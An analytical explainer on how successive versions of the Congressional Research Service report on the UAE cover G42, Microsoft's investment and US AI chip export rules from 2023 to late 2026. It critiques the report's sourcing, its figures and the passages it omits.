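# The Congressional Research Service on the UAE, G42 and AI chip exports

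## The report, its versions and the export rules behind it

The Congressional Research Service (CRS) is the part of the Library of Congress that researches policy questions for members of Congress and their committees. One of the countries it follows is the United Arab Emirates (UAE), a rich federation of seven principalities on the Persian Gulf that hosts US forces, trades heavily with China and wants to become a world center for artificial intelligence. To do that, it needs advanced chips designed by US companies, above all Nvidia, and the US government has to allow their export. Much of the argument in Washington has been about one buyer, Group 42 Holding (G42), an Abu Dhabi AI company chaired by the UAE's national security adviser, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed. Microsoft invested in G42 in 2024.

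CRS has followed these events in a single report, "The United Arab Emirates (UAE): Issues for U.S. Policy", which it reissues under the same number, RS21852, with a new date each time. Jeremy M. Sharp, a specialist in Middle Eastern affairs, has been its named author since January 2023. He writes about the UAE as a regional power and US partner, and the report covers AI chips as one part of that relationship.

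The Congressional Research Service (CRS) describes itself as "nonpartisan shared staff to congressional committees and Members of Congress" in the disclaimer that closes *The United Arab Emirates (UAE)* (2023). That shared role largely explains why CRS does not recommend policy. Its analysts work for both parties and both chambers, and an analyst who advised Congress to stop chip sales to the UAE would be siding with some of the members they serve against others. Sharp therefore presents members' positions side by side without choosing between them. In the summary of the January 2026 version, he describes a bill from Representative Sara Jacobs and Senator Chris Van Hollen to restrict arms exports to the UAE over its reported backing of a paramilitary force in Sudan. In the next sentence, he notes that other members, such as Senator Joni Ernst, have spoken in favor of the defense partnership.

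RS21852 is a CRS report, a long format with a table of contents, numbered footnotes and room for history. The January 2026 version is 18 pages long. CRS also publishes a two-page briefing called an In Focus, which covers the main points of one issue, but no In Focus on the UAE with a section on AI has turned up. The only short CRS publication on the country that has turned up is an Insight, a third format. *Attacks against the United Arab Emirates* (Sharp and Humud, 2022) covers that year's missile and drone strikes.

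### The versions

RS21852 predates the AI story. The earliest version found under that number is Katzman (2015), *The United Arab Emirates (UAE)*, dated 14 September 2015. Another dates from 21 August 2018. Kenneth Katzman, also a Middle East specialist at CRS, was still the author when CRS reissued the report on 15 April and 28 October 2021 and on 10 May 2022. Sharp replaced him as the named author between the versions of 17 August 2022 and 30 January 2023. There must be many more versions, because the archived copy from September 2023 is labelled "version 147".

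Five versions of the report are relevant to AI. The January 2026 text described here comes from Congress's own site, congress.gov. The September 2023, August 2024, May 2025 and September 2026 versions come from EveryCRSReport, an independent archive that keeps old versions and marks the changes between them. The archived copy of the September 2026 version shows no author's name.

| Version | Copy | Where AI appears | How much space |
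|---|---|---|---|
| 13 September 2023 | EveryCRSReport | In the China section (p. 13), through the job title of the UAE's minister for AI. No mention of G42 | One sentence |
| 8 August 2024 | EveryCRSReport (comparison page) | In a text box inside the China section (p. 12), headed "Artificial Intelligence (AI): The UAE, China, and U.S. Policy" | One box, eleven footnotes |
| 21 May 2025 | EveryCRSReport | In a section of its own under the same heading (pp. 9–10), and in the summary. G42 also appears on pp. 8 and 12 | Four paragraphs, eighteen footnotes |
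| 20 January 2026 | congress.gov | In a section under the same heading (pp. 12–13), and in the summary | Four paragraphs, ten footnotes |
| 30 September 2026 | EveryCRSReport | No AI section. In the summary, under "Damage to Critical Infrastructure, U.S. Assets, and AI", under "U.S.-Emirati Relations" and in the closing analysis | One full paragraph and a few sentences elsewhere |

The September 2023 version does not mention G42, but it does cover the underlying dispute. It quotes a State Department official, Barbara Leaf, telling senators in August 2022 of "concerns with Chinese inroads in the UAE's tech sector". It also quotes the AI minister, Omar Sultan al Olama, saying that the UAE would use Chinese technology where it made economic sense. By August 2024 the concern involved a specific company, G42, and Sharp covered it in a box. The box became a section in May 2025, after President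 Trump's visit to the Gulf had made chips a prominent issue in US-UAE relations.

The September 2026 version came out seven months into a war in which Iran had repeatedly struck the UAE. It discusses AI mainly as something Iranian drones can damage and as an area of competition with China. Its one sentence on G42 identifies it as a company in which Microsoft holds a minority stake. It omits the Chinese hardware in G42's data centers, which takes up a good part of the 2024 and 2025 accounts. It also omits a House committee's request that the Commerce Department consider blacklisting the company, which Sharp had already cut from the AI section in January 2026. A congressional aide who reads only the latest version will learn that Washington has loosened its chip rules for the UAE, but very little about why it had tightened them. The May 2025 version explains that most fully.

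### How an export license works

An export license is the government's permission for a named exporter to send a controlled item to a named recipient, often with conditions. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, grants licenses for sensitive civilian technology. Most goods don't need a license. Whether an item needs one depends on what it is, where it is going, who will receive it and how they plan to use it.

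In late 2023, the Biden Administration began requiring licenses for advanced AI chips bound for the UAE by extending to much of the Middle East the controls it had written for China a year earlier. *U.S. AI Statecraft*, from Georgetown University's research center CSET, describes that expansion as one of the constraints the administration put on the spread of AI abroad while it was also supporting Microsoft's partnership with G42. In July 2026, BIS moved the UAE into a more favored group of countries. According to Middle East AI News' *US to ease AI chip export rules for UAE*, approved companies, including G42, can now import chips without individual licenses. Earlier exports fell under the licensing system, which still applies to companies outside the approved group.

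The exporter normally applies for the license. This may be the chip seller, or a cloud company shipping chips to its own data center abroad, as Microsoft does in the UAE. The application states the item, quantity, recipient and intended use. BIS then consults the Departments of State, Defense and Energy, which can support the application, oppose it or ask for conditions. Officials weigh how powerful the chips are, who owns and runs the receiving company, what other business that company does and how likely the chips are to end up with someone else. They can approve the license, with or without conditions, or refuse it.

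The real bargaining is often over the terms. BIS can cap the number of chips and specify where they must stay, who may use them, and what security measures and records the exporter and recipient must maintain. The May 2025 version of the CRS report gives examples from the understanding the two governments reportedly reached during Trump's visit. The UAE pledged to keep the computing power inside the country, give remote access only to approved customers and set up audit trails, which are logs an inspector can later check.

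Recipients have since started building systems to meet such demands. G42 published plans for what it calls an enhanced assurance framework, which The National (2026), an Abu Dhabi newspaper, describes as a way to secure US chips from export through to daily use. Bloomberg Government's *US, UAE to ‘Deepen’ AI Export Controls Talks After Joint Meeting* (2026), published in April, reports that the State Department ties the UAE's continued access to chips to "demonstrable security compliance" and credits G42 with progress on a "Regulated Technology Environment" that is already running. A system in operation is stronger evidence than a planned framework, but outsiders can't judge from either how well the controls hold up when someone tries to get round them.

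The Entity List restricts exports by recipient. It names foreign companies, institutes and people that BIS regards as a risk to US security or foreign policy. Exporters need a license to send them items that would otherwise not require one, and BIS often starts by presuming it will refuse. The Chinese telecommunications company Huawei has been on the list since 2019. In its January 2024 letter to the Commerce Department, the House committee asked it to examine whether G42 and its subsidiaries should be added. Even the request was a serious threat to G42, because a listing could have ended its plans, which depend on US chips.

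### Diversion, and why China is the main worry

Diversion means passing a controlled item, or access to it, to someone the license does not allow. In the older form of diversion, someone ships chips to Dubai and then on to another country. The UAE is a large trading hub, and the September 2023 version of the CRS report describes a case unrelated to AI, in which US officials warned the Emirati government that computer chips and other goods with military uses were reaching Russia's armed forces through the UAE.

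A data center in Abu Dhabi can also give a customer in Shanghai access to AI chips without shipping them, by renting out their computing power over the internet. The customer can then train a model on chips that exporters could not legally ship to China. Customs inspections can't detect this, so the pledges on remote access and audit trails matter at least as much as a promise not to resell the hardware.

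Any US rival could in principle use either route. The discussion centers on China because the chip controls are mainly meant to slow its progress in advanced AI, and because G42 had worked with Chinese companies and used Huawei equipment. The Cipher Brief, a national security news site, reports that critics in both parties feared "backdoor" Chinese access to chips and data through the Gulf. According to Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, the AI Diffusion Rule, the January 2025 regulation that limited chip exports country by country, was partly meant to clamp down on chip smuggling to China. *UAE deepens AI links with US after past curbs over China*, a Reuters story published by KSL, attributes the earlier restrictions on the UAE to Washington's concern that China could get hold of the technology.

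Strict licensing could also push allies who cannot buy American chips toward China. Microsoft and Nvidia made that argument when they lobbied against the Biden-era rules, according to The National. The argument has some force for ordinary data center equipment, where Huawei is a real competitor, but looks weaker for the most advanced chips, at least for the period in question. Sharp observed in May 2025 that dependence on Nvidia "may have limited Emirati options". Lawfare similarly argues that each gigawatt of the AI infrastructure G42 wants to build takes hundreds of thousands of chips that, at the time of writing, only the United States could supply. If that was right, Washington had more room to insist on conditions than the companies' warning implied.

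### How to read the footnotes

CRS analysts do not have to obtain leaks or conduct interviews themselves, and on AI chips Sharp relies mostly on press reports. Of the ten footnotes in the AI section of the January 2026 version, five cite only newspapers or news agencies, two cite Microsoft's announcement of its UAE investments, two cite the White House or the State Department, and one combines two *Financial Times* articles with the text of the AI Diffusion Rule. The balance was similar in the May 2025 version, where thirteen of eighteen footnotes cite the press. Little of this is improper, since governments publish few details of chip deals while they are negotiating them. But many statements in the report are only as reliable as the news stories they are based on, and readers have to check the footnotes to find out which.

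The number people most often take from these versions is 500,000 chips a year. In the AI section of the January 2026 version, Sharp writes that "one report indicated" that the Trump Administration was weighing whether to let the UAE buy that many of Nvidia's most advanced chips each year from 2025 to 2027. The footnote cites a Bloomberg article of 13 May 2025, whose headline also describes the sale as under consideration. The section cites no government document for the number. The summary on the first page omits the hedge and states that the two governments "announced Emirati plans" to buy the chips. The archive's comparison of the May 2025 and January 2026 texts shows that CRS corrected the year of Trump's visit from 2024 to 2025 but left the claim about the chips in the same paragraph unchanged.

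Sharp's September 2026 text cites the July rule in a footnote by its full title, "Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates under the Export Administration Regulations", with the issuing office and the dates, so readers can look it up and check which companies it covers and on what terms. The same footnote cites Reuters for the practical effect, that UAE AI companies "may no longer need" individual licenses for chips and servers, and introduces this with "according to one account". The summary again omits this attribution and presents the claim as CRS's own description of the rule.

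## G42 and Microsoft's investment, 2023 to 2025

The August 2024 version of the CRS report discusses G42 in a box on a page about Emirati-Chinese military ties, next to the UAE's plan to buy training aircraft from a Chinese state-owned company. Sharp calls G42 one of the UAE's premier AI companies. He reports that US officials warned the Emirati government to choose between Western and Chinese partners in AI because G42's data centers contained Huawei hardware. After negotiations, Emirati officials promised to work more closely with US companies on data security and to divest from Chinese companies. They also promised that G42 would cut ties with Huawei.

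The May 2025 version repeats most of this almost word for word but adds, as the box does not, that G42 is "run by" Sheikh Tahnoon, a brother of the UAE's president. Sharp also describes Tahnoon as a deputy ruler of Abu Dhabi who oversees more than a trillion dollars in Emirati assets. "Run by" is a little loose, because Tahnoon is the chairman. The chief executive is Peng Xiao, who gave up US citizenship to become an Emirati, according to *The United Arab Emirates’ AI Ambitions*, a study from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. But Tahnoon's positions in both the company and the government make it hard to separate G42's commercial interests from state policy. When he went to Washington in March 2025 to discuss AI cooperation, he also met Satya Nadella, the chief executive of Microsoft, which had by then agreed to invest $1.5 billion in G42. Sharp reports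 the trip but doesn't point out this overlap.

### The break with China

Sharp dates the promises to 2024, which is too late for G42 itself. One of his own footnotes cites a *Financial Times* article of 7 December 2023 about the company's vow to phase out Chinese hardware. Fortune (2023) reported the same day that G42 would phase out purchases from Huawei, which had supplied it with servers and other data center equipment. A G42 representative told the CSIS researchers that the company had sold its stakes in three Chinese technology firms, including TikTok's owner ByteDance, a month earlier. So G42 had begun to reduce its ties to China before the House committee wrote its letter in January 2024 and Microsoft announced its investment in April.

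However, the two companies were already working together in 2023, and the prospect of a bigger deal may have been part of the motive. The Bloomberg story that Sharp cites for the 500,000 chips, also carried by Fortune (2025), describes G42's agreement to divest from Huawei as clearing the way for Microsoft's investment.

CSIS researchers visited the UAE in late 2024, where they interviewed officials and executives and toured a data center. The UAE embassy in Washington helped arrange some of the meetings. G42 told them it had scrapped Chinese hardware worth $1.7 billion to $2 billion, though one representative admitted that much of it had already lost a good deal of its value. Microsoft officials said their staff had visited G42's facilities and seen Huawei equipment being removed. Neither company was disinterested, since both wanted export licenses at the time, but Microsoft's account is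 at least based on what its own employees saw.

The evidence on the investments is weaker. Bloomberg reported in July 2024 that G42's Chinese holdings had gone to Lunate, a new Abu Dhabi investment company that Tahnoon also oversees. CSIS concludes that the transfer looks more like a reorganization than a true divestment. Sharp does not mention Lunate in any of his AI sections, although Bloomberg's story came out before the August 2024 version.

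Some of G42's partners also kept their Chinese ties. As of 2021, the state-owned telecommunications company e& held 40% of Khazna, the main developer of Microsoft's AI data centers in the UAE, and G42 held the rest. In February 2024, e& signed a new memorandum with Huawei covering energy-efficient networks and data centers. One senior Emirati strategist told the researchers that a complete decoupling from China would be "anathema" to the country's policymakers. Others said that decoupling was an accurate term only for AI. Sharp's statement that officials promised to "divest from Chinese companies" does not convey how narrow the promise was.

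### Microsoft's stake

Microsoft announced in April 2024 that it would invest $1.5 billion in G42 for a minority stake, without giving the percentage. Brad Smith, Microsoft's vice chair and president, would join G42's board. G42 would move its data platform and other essential infrastructure to Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, and the two companies would jointly sell AI and cloud services in the Middle East, Central Asia and Africa. They would also support a $1 billion fund to train developers. Microsoft did not mention Tahnoon in the announcement, but *Microsoft invests $1.5 billion in Emirati AI company G42* (2024), an Associated Press story published by Fortune, mentioned him in its first sentence.

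G42 executives told the CSIS researchers that they had at first wanted only a partnership, not capital. They and Microsoft both said the turning point was G42's plan for a one-gigawatt data center in Kenya, which persuaded Microsoft's leaders that G42 could open up markets in developing countries. G42 also offered Microsoft access to customers in the UAE, where the law requires some sensitive data, including most health records, to stay in the country. G42's own health company had collected about 700,000 DNA samples that needed storage and analysis.

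Microsoft also had an argument for Washington. A senior executive told CSIS researchers that once the UAE's AI systems ran on American infrastructure, going back to Huawei would soon become prohibitively difficult. CSIS is somewhat skeptical, with good reason. G42 was already the largest customer of Cerebras, an American chip startup, had recently begun working with Qualcomm, and was writing software that would let its customers ignore which chips they were using. If G42 could switch between American suppliers, it might one day be able to switch to a Chinese one. For the time being, though, US export controls also covered Cerebras and Qualcomm, and China could not produce advanced chips in the quantities G42 wanted.

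### The assurance agreement

The safeguards are in the Intergovernmental Assurance Agreement, which, despite its name, is a contract between Microsoft and G42. The two governments were closely consulted, and Microsoft describes the agreement as giving them assurances, but it does not name either government as a party. Sharp quotes Microsoft on the consultation in May 2025 but does not say who the parties are, so a congressional reader could easily mistake the contract for an agreement between states. He also writes that it governs the whole deal, but according to Microsoft's announcement, it governs only the companies' work on security and on compliance with trade, responsible AI and business integrity rules.

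The text does not appear to be public. The fullest official description is in Microsoft (2025), a blog post by Smith from November of that year. According to Smith, the agreement commits both companies to meet or exceed US standards in these areas:

- cybersecurity and physical security
- export controls and technology transfer
- data protection and responsible AI
- checks on who their customers are, which the industry calls "know your customer"

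Smith adds that Microsoft consulted members and staff from both parties in both houses of Congress while drafting the agreement, and changed it in response. He does not say who audits G42's compliance, what happens after a breach, or whether either government can enforce the terms.

CSIS cites a September 2024 report by the news site Semafor that US Defense Department contractors test Microsoft-operated G42 data centers for breaches that China could exploit. The deal also reportedly bars G42 from using Microsoft's services or AI chips for surveillance, and requires G42 to get Microsoft's permission before sharing the technology with other governments or with militaries. Microsoft mentions none of these terms in its two announcements, though they are the ones that would matter most to Congress.

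G42 showed CSIS researchers documents listing its controls. These include more than 100 measures that G42 said it had voluntarily adopted from a catalog published by NIST, the US standards agency, and closer checks on customers who train the most advanced models. One executive complained that compliance had raised costs so much that G42 was losing customers to less strict competitors. CSIS found nothing to contradict the companies' claim that security at the data center matched normal US commercial practice. It also notes that such practice may not stop a foreign intelligence service, and that a list of controls is little evidence of how well a company applies them.

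### What changed between May 2025 and January 2026

Eight months after the May 2025 text, Sharp rewrote the AI section. The parts that bear on G42 and Microsoft compare as follows.

| Subject | May 2025 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Work with Chinese companies | Emirati companies "have partnered" with them | They did so during "initial efforts" to build the sector |
| Huawei hardware at G42 | Given as the reason for the US warning | Removed. Huawei appears only in a quotation about G42's chip license |
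| US warning to choose sides | Stated directly | Replaced by a sentence on the Biden Administration's attempts to discourage work with China |
| Dependence on Nvidia | May have limited the UAE's options | Removed. Nvidia appears as a supplier |
| Promises of 2024 | Data security, divestment, and a break between G42 and Huawei | Data security and divestment |
| Microsoft and OpenAI partnerships | Began after the promises | The same |
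| Assurance agreement | Named, with Microsoft's description | Removed |
| Remaining risks | An unnamed US official calls it a "trust but verify scenario" | Removed |
| Domestic surveillance | Human rights groups have raised concerns | Removed |
| Microsoft's wider UAE spending | Not mentioned | Over $15 billion by 2029 |

The January 2026 version mentions G42's Chinese ties only in a parenthetical note that the company "had previously done business with China". Sharp does not say that anyone had settled the earlier concerns. He had to make room for new licenses and investments in about the same space, but he cut most of the material that would help a reader judge the new deals.

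The assurance agreement is the strangest omission. Sharp dropped it even though he now had a better source for it. Smith's November 2025 post, which the new section cites for the investment and for Microsoft's chip licenses, describes the agreement in more detail than Microsoft had given when it announced the deal.

Removing the May 2025 sentence on surveillance was also a loss, although it referred only to the monitoring of the UAE's population in general and did not mention G42. G42 has a more direct link to surveillance through DarkMatter. CSIS recounts a *Wired* investigation into this state-controlled Emirati firm, which was involved in hacking and mass surveillance of journalists, activists and opponents of the government. DarkMatter was dissolved after a scandal in 2019, and G42 reportedly absorbed large parts of it. That history makes the reported ban on surveillance in the Microsoft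 deal important, but the January 2026 section mentions neither the concern about surveillance nor the ban.

Both versions date OpenAI's partnership with G42 to 2024, after the Emirati promises, but neither has a footnote for the date, and it is doubtful. The partnership may have begun in October 2023, but this is unconfirmed because the original announcement has not been found. The date matters because Sharp presents the OpenAI and Microsoft partnerships as following from the UAE's turn away from China. If OpenAI partnered with G42 in October 2023, it did so before G42's public pledge on Huawei, and only Microsoft's investment fits his sequence.

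### The $15.2 billion

Sharp writes in January 2026 that Microsoft had announced "its intention to invest over $15 billion in the UAE by 2029", including $1.5 billion in G42. The total is right, but the wording makes it sound like new money. Microsoft counts from 2023 and divides the total into two periods. Amounts here are in billions of dollars.

| Period | Stake in G42 | Capital spending, mainly data centers | Operating expenses and cost of goods sold | Total |
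|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 to 2025 | 1.5 | more than 4.6 | more than 1.2 | just over 7.3 |
| 2026 to 2029 | none listed | more than 5.5 | almost 2.4 | more than 7.9 |

Nearly half of the program therefore fell in the period that ended three weeks before CRS issued the January version. The $1.5 billion is the investment Microsoft announced in April 2024. Sharp mentions the 2024 partnership two paragraphs earlier without giving its value, so a reader could reasonably conclude that Microsoft was buying a second stake.

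About $3.6 billion of the total, nearly a quarter, is operating expenses and the cost of goods sold. This is real spending in the UAE, but it covers ordinary business costs that many people would not call investment. The best indicator of new AI capacity is the roughly $5.5 billion for data centers and other infrastructure from 2026 onward, about a third of the total.

### G42's search for American owners

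The September 2026 version mentions G42 only in a clause about Microsoft's minority stake. The clause was still correct, but by then G42 was considering a much larger change in its ownership.

In July, the Dubai newspaper Al Bayan summarized a *Wall Street Journal* report that G42 was considering selling some of its shares to American investors (*«وول ستريت جورنال»: «جي 42» تبحث بيع أسهم إلى مستثمرين أمريكيين*, 2026). On 3 September, Al Bayan relayed a Bloomberg report of exploratory talks to raise billions of dollars (*«جي 42» تدرس جمع مليارات الدولارات*, 2026). A day later, Bloomberg cited people familiar with the matter as saying that G42 executives had held exploratory talks about selling a majority stake to American companies. The news aggregator AInauten lists that story as *Abu Dhabi's G42 Weighs US Ownership to Safeguard AI Chip Access*.

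The reason was access to chips. According to TNW's *G42 gave up Huawei, then let Washington watch its data centres* (2026), which summarizes the Bloomberg story, G42 can buy advanced chips without a US license only until about April 2027, and would need a different corporate structure to keep doing so after that. G42 could take on an American majority shareholder or set up a new company in the United States. It had made no final decision and would not comment on the talks.

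Microsoft, an American company, needed licenses even to ship chips to its own data centers in the UAE, and a future administration could tighten the rules again. TNW therefore goes too far in arguing that American ownership would turn a license into a property right because it is the only arrangement that needs no renewal. A sale would still raise new questions for Congress about how much control Tahnoon kept over G42 and what became of the assurance agreement that Microsoft had negotiated as a minority shareholder. The September version of the CRS report, issued 26 days after Bloomberg's story, did not mention the talks.

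## Chip export decisions, January 2025 to late 2026

In December 2024, according to Axios, the Biden Administration licensed exports of advanced AI chips to a data center that Microsoft runs in the UAE. A month later, in its last week in office, it issued a rule meant to govern such exports worldwide.

### The AI Diffusion Rule

The AI Diffusion Rule would have sorted countries into tiers and set different licensing terms for each. It also covered some model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI model. According to GAO, Congress's audit office, the rule took effect on 13 January 2025, and exporters had to start complying with most of it on 15 May. The Trump Administration intervened two days before that deadline. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025), BIS told its officials not to enforce the rule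 and promised to formally rescind and replace it.

The rescission took another 18 months. In the meantime, as the law firm Pillsbury points out, companies had to judge for themselves how risky it was to ignore a regulation that BIS had not yet repealed. BIS removed most of it on 19 November 2026, as part of a new rule on remote access to chips.

The January 2026 version of the CRS report covers the Diffusion Rule in half a sentence and does not mention its withdrawal. Sharp writes that the Biden Administration "enacted additional regulations on chip exports that limited exports to the UAE", and his footnote cites the text of the rule. But BIS dropped the rule before exporters had to comply with its main limits. An older license requirement, from 2023, held up chips for the UAE. After the withdrawal, BIS continued to enforce that requirement for several groups of countries, including Country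 Group D:4, which is based on concerns about missile technology and still included the UAE. Microsoft and G42 therefore both needed licenses in late 2025, months after the Trump Administration had abandoned the Diffusion Rule.

### The May 2025 deal and the 500,000 chips

President Trump visited Abu Dhabi two days after BIS announced the withdrawal. According to Sharp, the two governments signed agreements in which the UAE promised to invest in data centers and safeguard against diversion. According to the White House fact sheet he cites, the UAE agreed to build or finance data centers in the United States at least as large and powerful as those in the UAE. Without that detail, the investment promise could be mistaken for a plan to build in the UAE.

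Those plans centered on a five-gigawatt Abu Dhabi campus, which the January 2026 version does not mention. According to EconoTimes' *G42 Chief Says UAE Aims to Export AI Services*, G42 is to build part of the campus, a one-gigawatt cluster called Stargate UAE.

The January version's summary and body differ on whether the sale of 500,000 Nvidia chips a year was an announced plan or one that Washington was still "weighing". The body is more reliable. It also says that the Administration kept deliberating over its chip policy for the UAE after the visit, so the visit is very unlikely to have settled the matter. The July 2026 export rule, which BIS describes as consistent with the May 2025 framework, doesn't mention 500,000 chips or any other quantity.

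Under the proposal Bloomberg described, the UAE would have received 1.5 million chips from 2025 to 2027. G42 would have received 100,000 a year, and US companies building data centers in the country would have received the other 400,000 a year. The only G42 license in the January version is for up to 35,000 chips, about a third of G42's proposed share for one year and less than 12% of its three-year total of 300,000. A license only permits a purchase, so fewer chips may have been delivered.

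### The licenses of late 2025

Sharp writes that in September 2025 the Commerce Department approved licenses for Microsoft to ship "the equivalent of over 80,000 Nvidia advanced GPUs" to the UAE. GPUs are the chips that do most AI work. His source is Brad Smith's November 2025 post, but Smith writes there that Microsoft had already accumulated the equivalent of 21,500 Nvidia A100 chips in the UAE under Biden-era licenses, and that the September licenses allowed it to ship the equivalent of 60,400 more. The "over 80,000" is evidently the sum of the two, so about a quarter of it predates the Trump Administration's approvals.

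Smith counted in A100s, a model from 2020, but the September licenses were for the far more powerful GB300. Microsoft could therefore ship many fewer than 60,400 chips. Sharp doesn't mention the A100 and describes the 60,400 simply as "advanced GPUs".

The next sentence covers G42's license, which the Commerce Department announced in November 2025. It allowed G42 to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300s, and a Saudi company received the same. This gave G42 more computing power than Microsoft, although Microsoft's number is more than twice as large. Microsoft's number is in A100s, and a GB300 does far more than twice the work of an A100. A member of Congress who wanted to know whether the Administration was favoring American operators over the Emirati one would draw the wrong conclusion from the CRS paragraph.

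Sharp's wording for the G42 license, "Nvidia's chips and GB300 servers or their equivalents", also blurs the distinction between chips and servers. The Commerce Department counted chips, and a single GB300 rack holds 72 of them. The department made the approval conditional on security and reporting requirements but did not publish the terms. Citing the *Wall Street Journal*, Sharp says the requirements were meant to keep the chips from benefiting China and Huawei.

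In January 2026 the UAE joined Pax Silica, a US-led group of countries that cooperate on the supply chain for computing. Of the two CRS versions that mention it, Sharp's from January calls it an initiative to secure supplies of the critical minerals used to make advanced computer technology. The September 2026 version calls it the State Department's "multilateral AI and supply chain security initiative", which is more accurate because the declaration also covers semiconductors, AI infrastructure and logistics. Joining did not entitle the UAE to any chips, but it publicly aligned the UAE with the United States on AI six months before BIS changed the country's export status.

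### The July 2026 rule

BIS made that change in a rule, *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026), which took effect on 10 July 2026 and appeared in the Federal Register four days later. The rule removed the UAE from Country Groups D:3 and D:4, which restrict exports over concerns about chemical and biological weapons (D:3) and missiles (D:4). It added the UAE to Country Group A:5, whose members get the widest use of license exceptions. These exceptions allow exports without individual licenses if the exporter meets certain conditions.

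On its own, the move would have let every buyer in the UAE receive AI chips without a license, because BIS was not enforcing the chip license requirement for A:5 countries. BIS prevented this by naming the UAE in the requirement and exempting a list of approved recipients. A chip can go to the UAE without a license only if the final recipient and all end users are on the list.

| Approved recipient | AI chips without a license | Strategic Trade Authorization | End date |
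|---|---|---|---|
| UAE government agencies, including the armed forces | Yes | Yes | None |
| G42 (including G42 Cloud Technology) and Core42, its cloud and AI infrastructure company | Yes | No | 6 April 2027 |
| Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI, with their subsidiaries | Yes | Yes | None |

Strategic Trade Authorization is a license exception for a wide range of sensitive goods, including some military items. For the American companies, BIS had in mind more ordinary items, such as thermal cameras to guard data centers. State-owned companies do not count as government agencies, so government ownership alone does not qualify an Emirati firm for the list.

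G42's authorization ends on 6 April 2027, but the rule describes the expiry in two different ways. According to the introduction, if G42 and Core42 "fail to become U.S. companies" by that date, they will have to apply to keep their status. Under the regulation itself, their authorization expires automatically unless BIS issues a further notice. G42 could therefore reorganize as an American company before then and still lose its exemption if BIS issued no notice. BIS also does not define a US company. The eight American firms qualify by the location of their headquarters, while G42's reported talks have been about share ownership, and it isn't clear that selling a majority stake would be enough.

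After expiry, G42 could still buy American chips by going back to individual licenses, or it could apply for a place on the list through a process open to any company in the UAE. The Commerce Secretary decides these applications within 30 days, in consultation with the Secretary of State and the president's national security adviser. The Departments of Defense and Energy, which take part in ordinary license reviews, have no stated role. The omission is notable because the rule sets no cap on how many chips an approved recipient may buy.

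MGX, an Abu Dhabi state-backed investment firm with ties to a Trump family business, is not on the list, but BIS says in the introduction that it "intends to favorably review" license applications involving the company. This statement is one sentence in a 17-page document, according to ChinaTechNews' *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* (2026), a reposted CNBC story. MGX still needs licenses, and the sentence gives it no legal right to one, but it signals to the officials who handle those applications that their agency is inclined to approve them.

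The September 2026 CRS version summarizes these decisions by saying that UAE AI companies "may no longer need" individual licenses for chips and servers. Its source is a Reuters story, Freifeld (2026), *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment*, which names G42 and Core42 among the companies that "no longer need licenses". By adding "may" and dropping the names, CRS casts doubt on the exemption for G42 and Core42, which was already in effect when it issued the report. The wording also implies that any other Emirati AI company might be exempt, when each still needed a license unless BIS had since approved it. The report also leaves out the April 2027 date, the fact about the rule that Congress could most easily plan around.

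Law firms' explanations of the rule to exporters were more careful, although they do not quite agree. Squire Patton Boggs' *US Extends EAR Enhanced Favourable Treatment to the UAE* says the press exaggerated, since the rule widens access to license exceptions but leaves the licensing requirements in place. This is true of military goods and satellites. For chips, Covington's *US Department of Commerce Grants the UAE Additional License Exception Eligibility* (2026) is more accurate in saying that the named parties can receive them "without a license or license exception".

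### The argument over security

BIS bases its case for the rule mainly on the alliance. It cites decades of cooperation against Iran, the UAE's part in the US-Israeli strikes that began in February 2026, its rank as the largest US trading partner in the Middle East, and over $1 trillion of Emirati investment in the United States. These are reasons to reward a partner, but they are little help in judging whether the chips will be diverted. On diversion, BIS describes the UAE as "a regional leader" in export controls and notes that BIS keeps an export control officer there to work with the local authorities.

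The September 2026 CRS version contains evidence against that description but does not connect it to chips. Its section on Iran says that Iranian-linked businesses have long used Dubai's special economic zones to evade sanctions, and calls Emirati enforcement "notoriously uneven". Data centers in Abu Dhabi are easier to monitor than trading companies in Dubai, so the sanctions record does not prove that G42 would let chips be diverted, but it is a reason to want evidence beyond BIS's assurances about the controls.

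Critics of the rule worried more about rented computing power than about smuggled chips. They fear that the capacity G42 can now buy without limit will end up leased to Beijing, according to *Trump sblocca i chip per gli Emirati, nonostante il rischio cinese* (Mattone, 2026), an analysis in the Italian newspaper *Il Foglio*. Core42's chief executive, Talal Al Kaissi, rejected some of the commentary as "inaccurate". The company says the new status will make AI more secure, according to *US decision to raise UAE export status will strengthen AI security* (Combs, 2026), a story in *The National*. Core42 is one of the two Emirati companies that gained most from the rule, so its assurance carries little weight without independent evidence. The expiry date does give Core42 and G42 a strong motive to behave well until April 2027, because they could lose their exemption if there is a scandal before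 then.

On the law as it stood in July, the critics had a good point. The requirement that all end users be on the approved list did not exclude Chinese cloud customers, although it looks as if it would. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), from the law firm Wiley Rein, explains that BIS had said in 2009, and again in 2014, that providing computing power over the internet was not subject to its regulations. A company in Shanghai that rented time on chips in Abu Dhabi was therefore not receiving an export. Any protection had to come from the terms of individual licenses or from promises by the UAE and its companies. The July rule removed the need for a license and put no published security conditions in its place.

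BIS closed much of this gap with a new rule in November 2026. Exporters now need a license for advanced chips if they know that a data center will use them to provide "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in, or with an ultimate parent in, China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. In its press release, BIS (2026) said that the rule would stop companies from getting around chip restrictions through data centers in third countries. It also said, unusually, that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written the rule.

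This applies to G42 as well. The July rule states that a place on the approved list does not override restrictions based on how a buyer uses an item, and BIS put the new requirement among those restrictions. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) sets out the details:

- The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", BIS's measure of chip power. By Nvidia's published figures, that is roughly 750 of its H100 chips.
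- Data centers that share their work over a network count together, so an operator cannot stay under the threshold by splitting a customer's work between linked sites.
- The rule covers later changes of use. A data center that starts out serving only Emirati customers can't switch to Chinese ones above the threshold without a license.
- Data centers that already provided this much power to such customers have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a license or "face future export restrictions".

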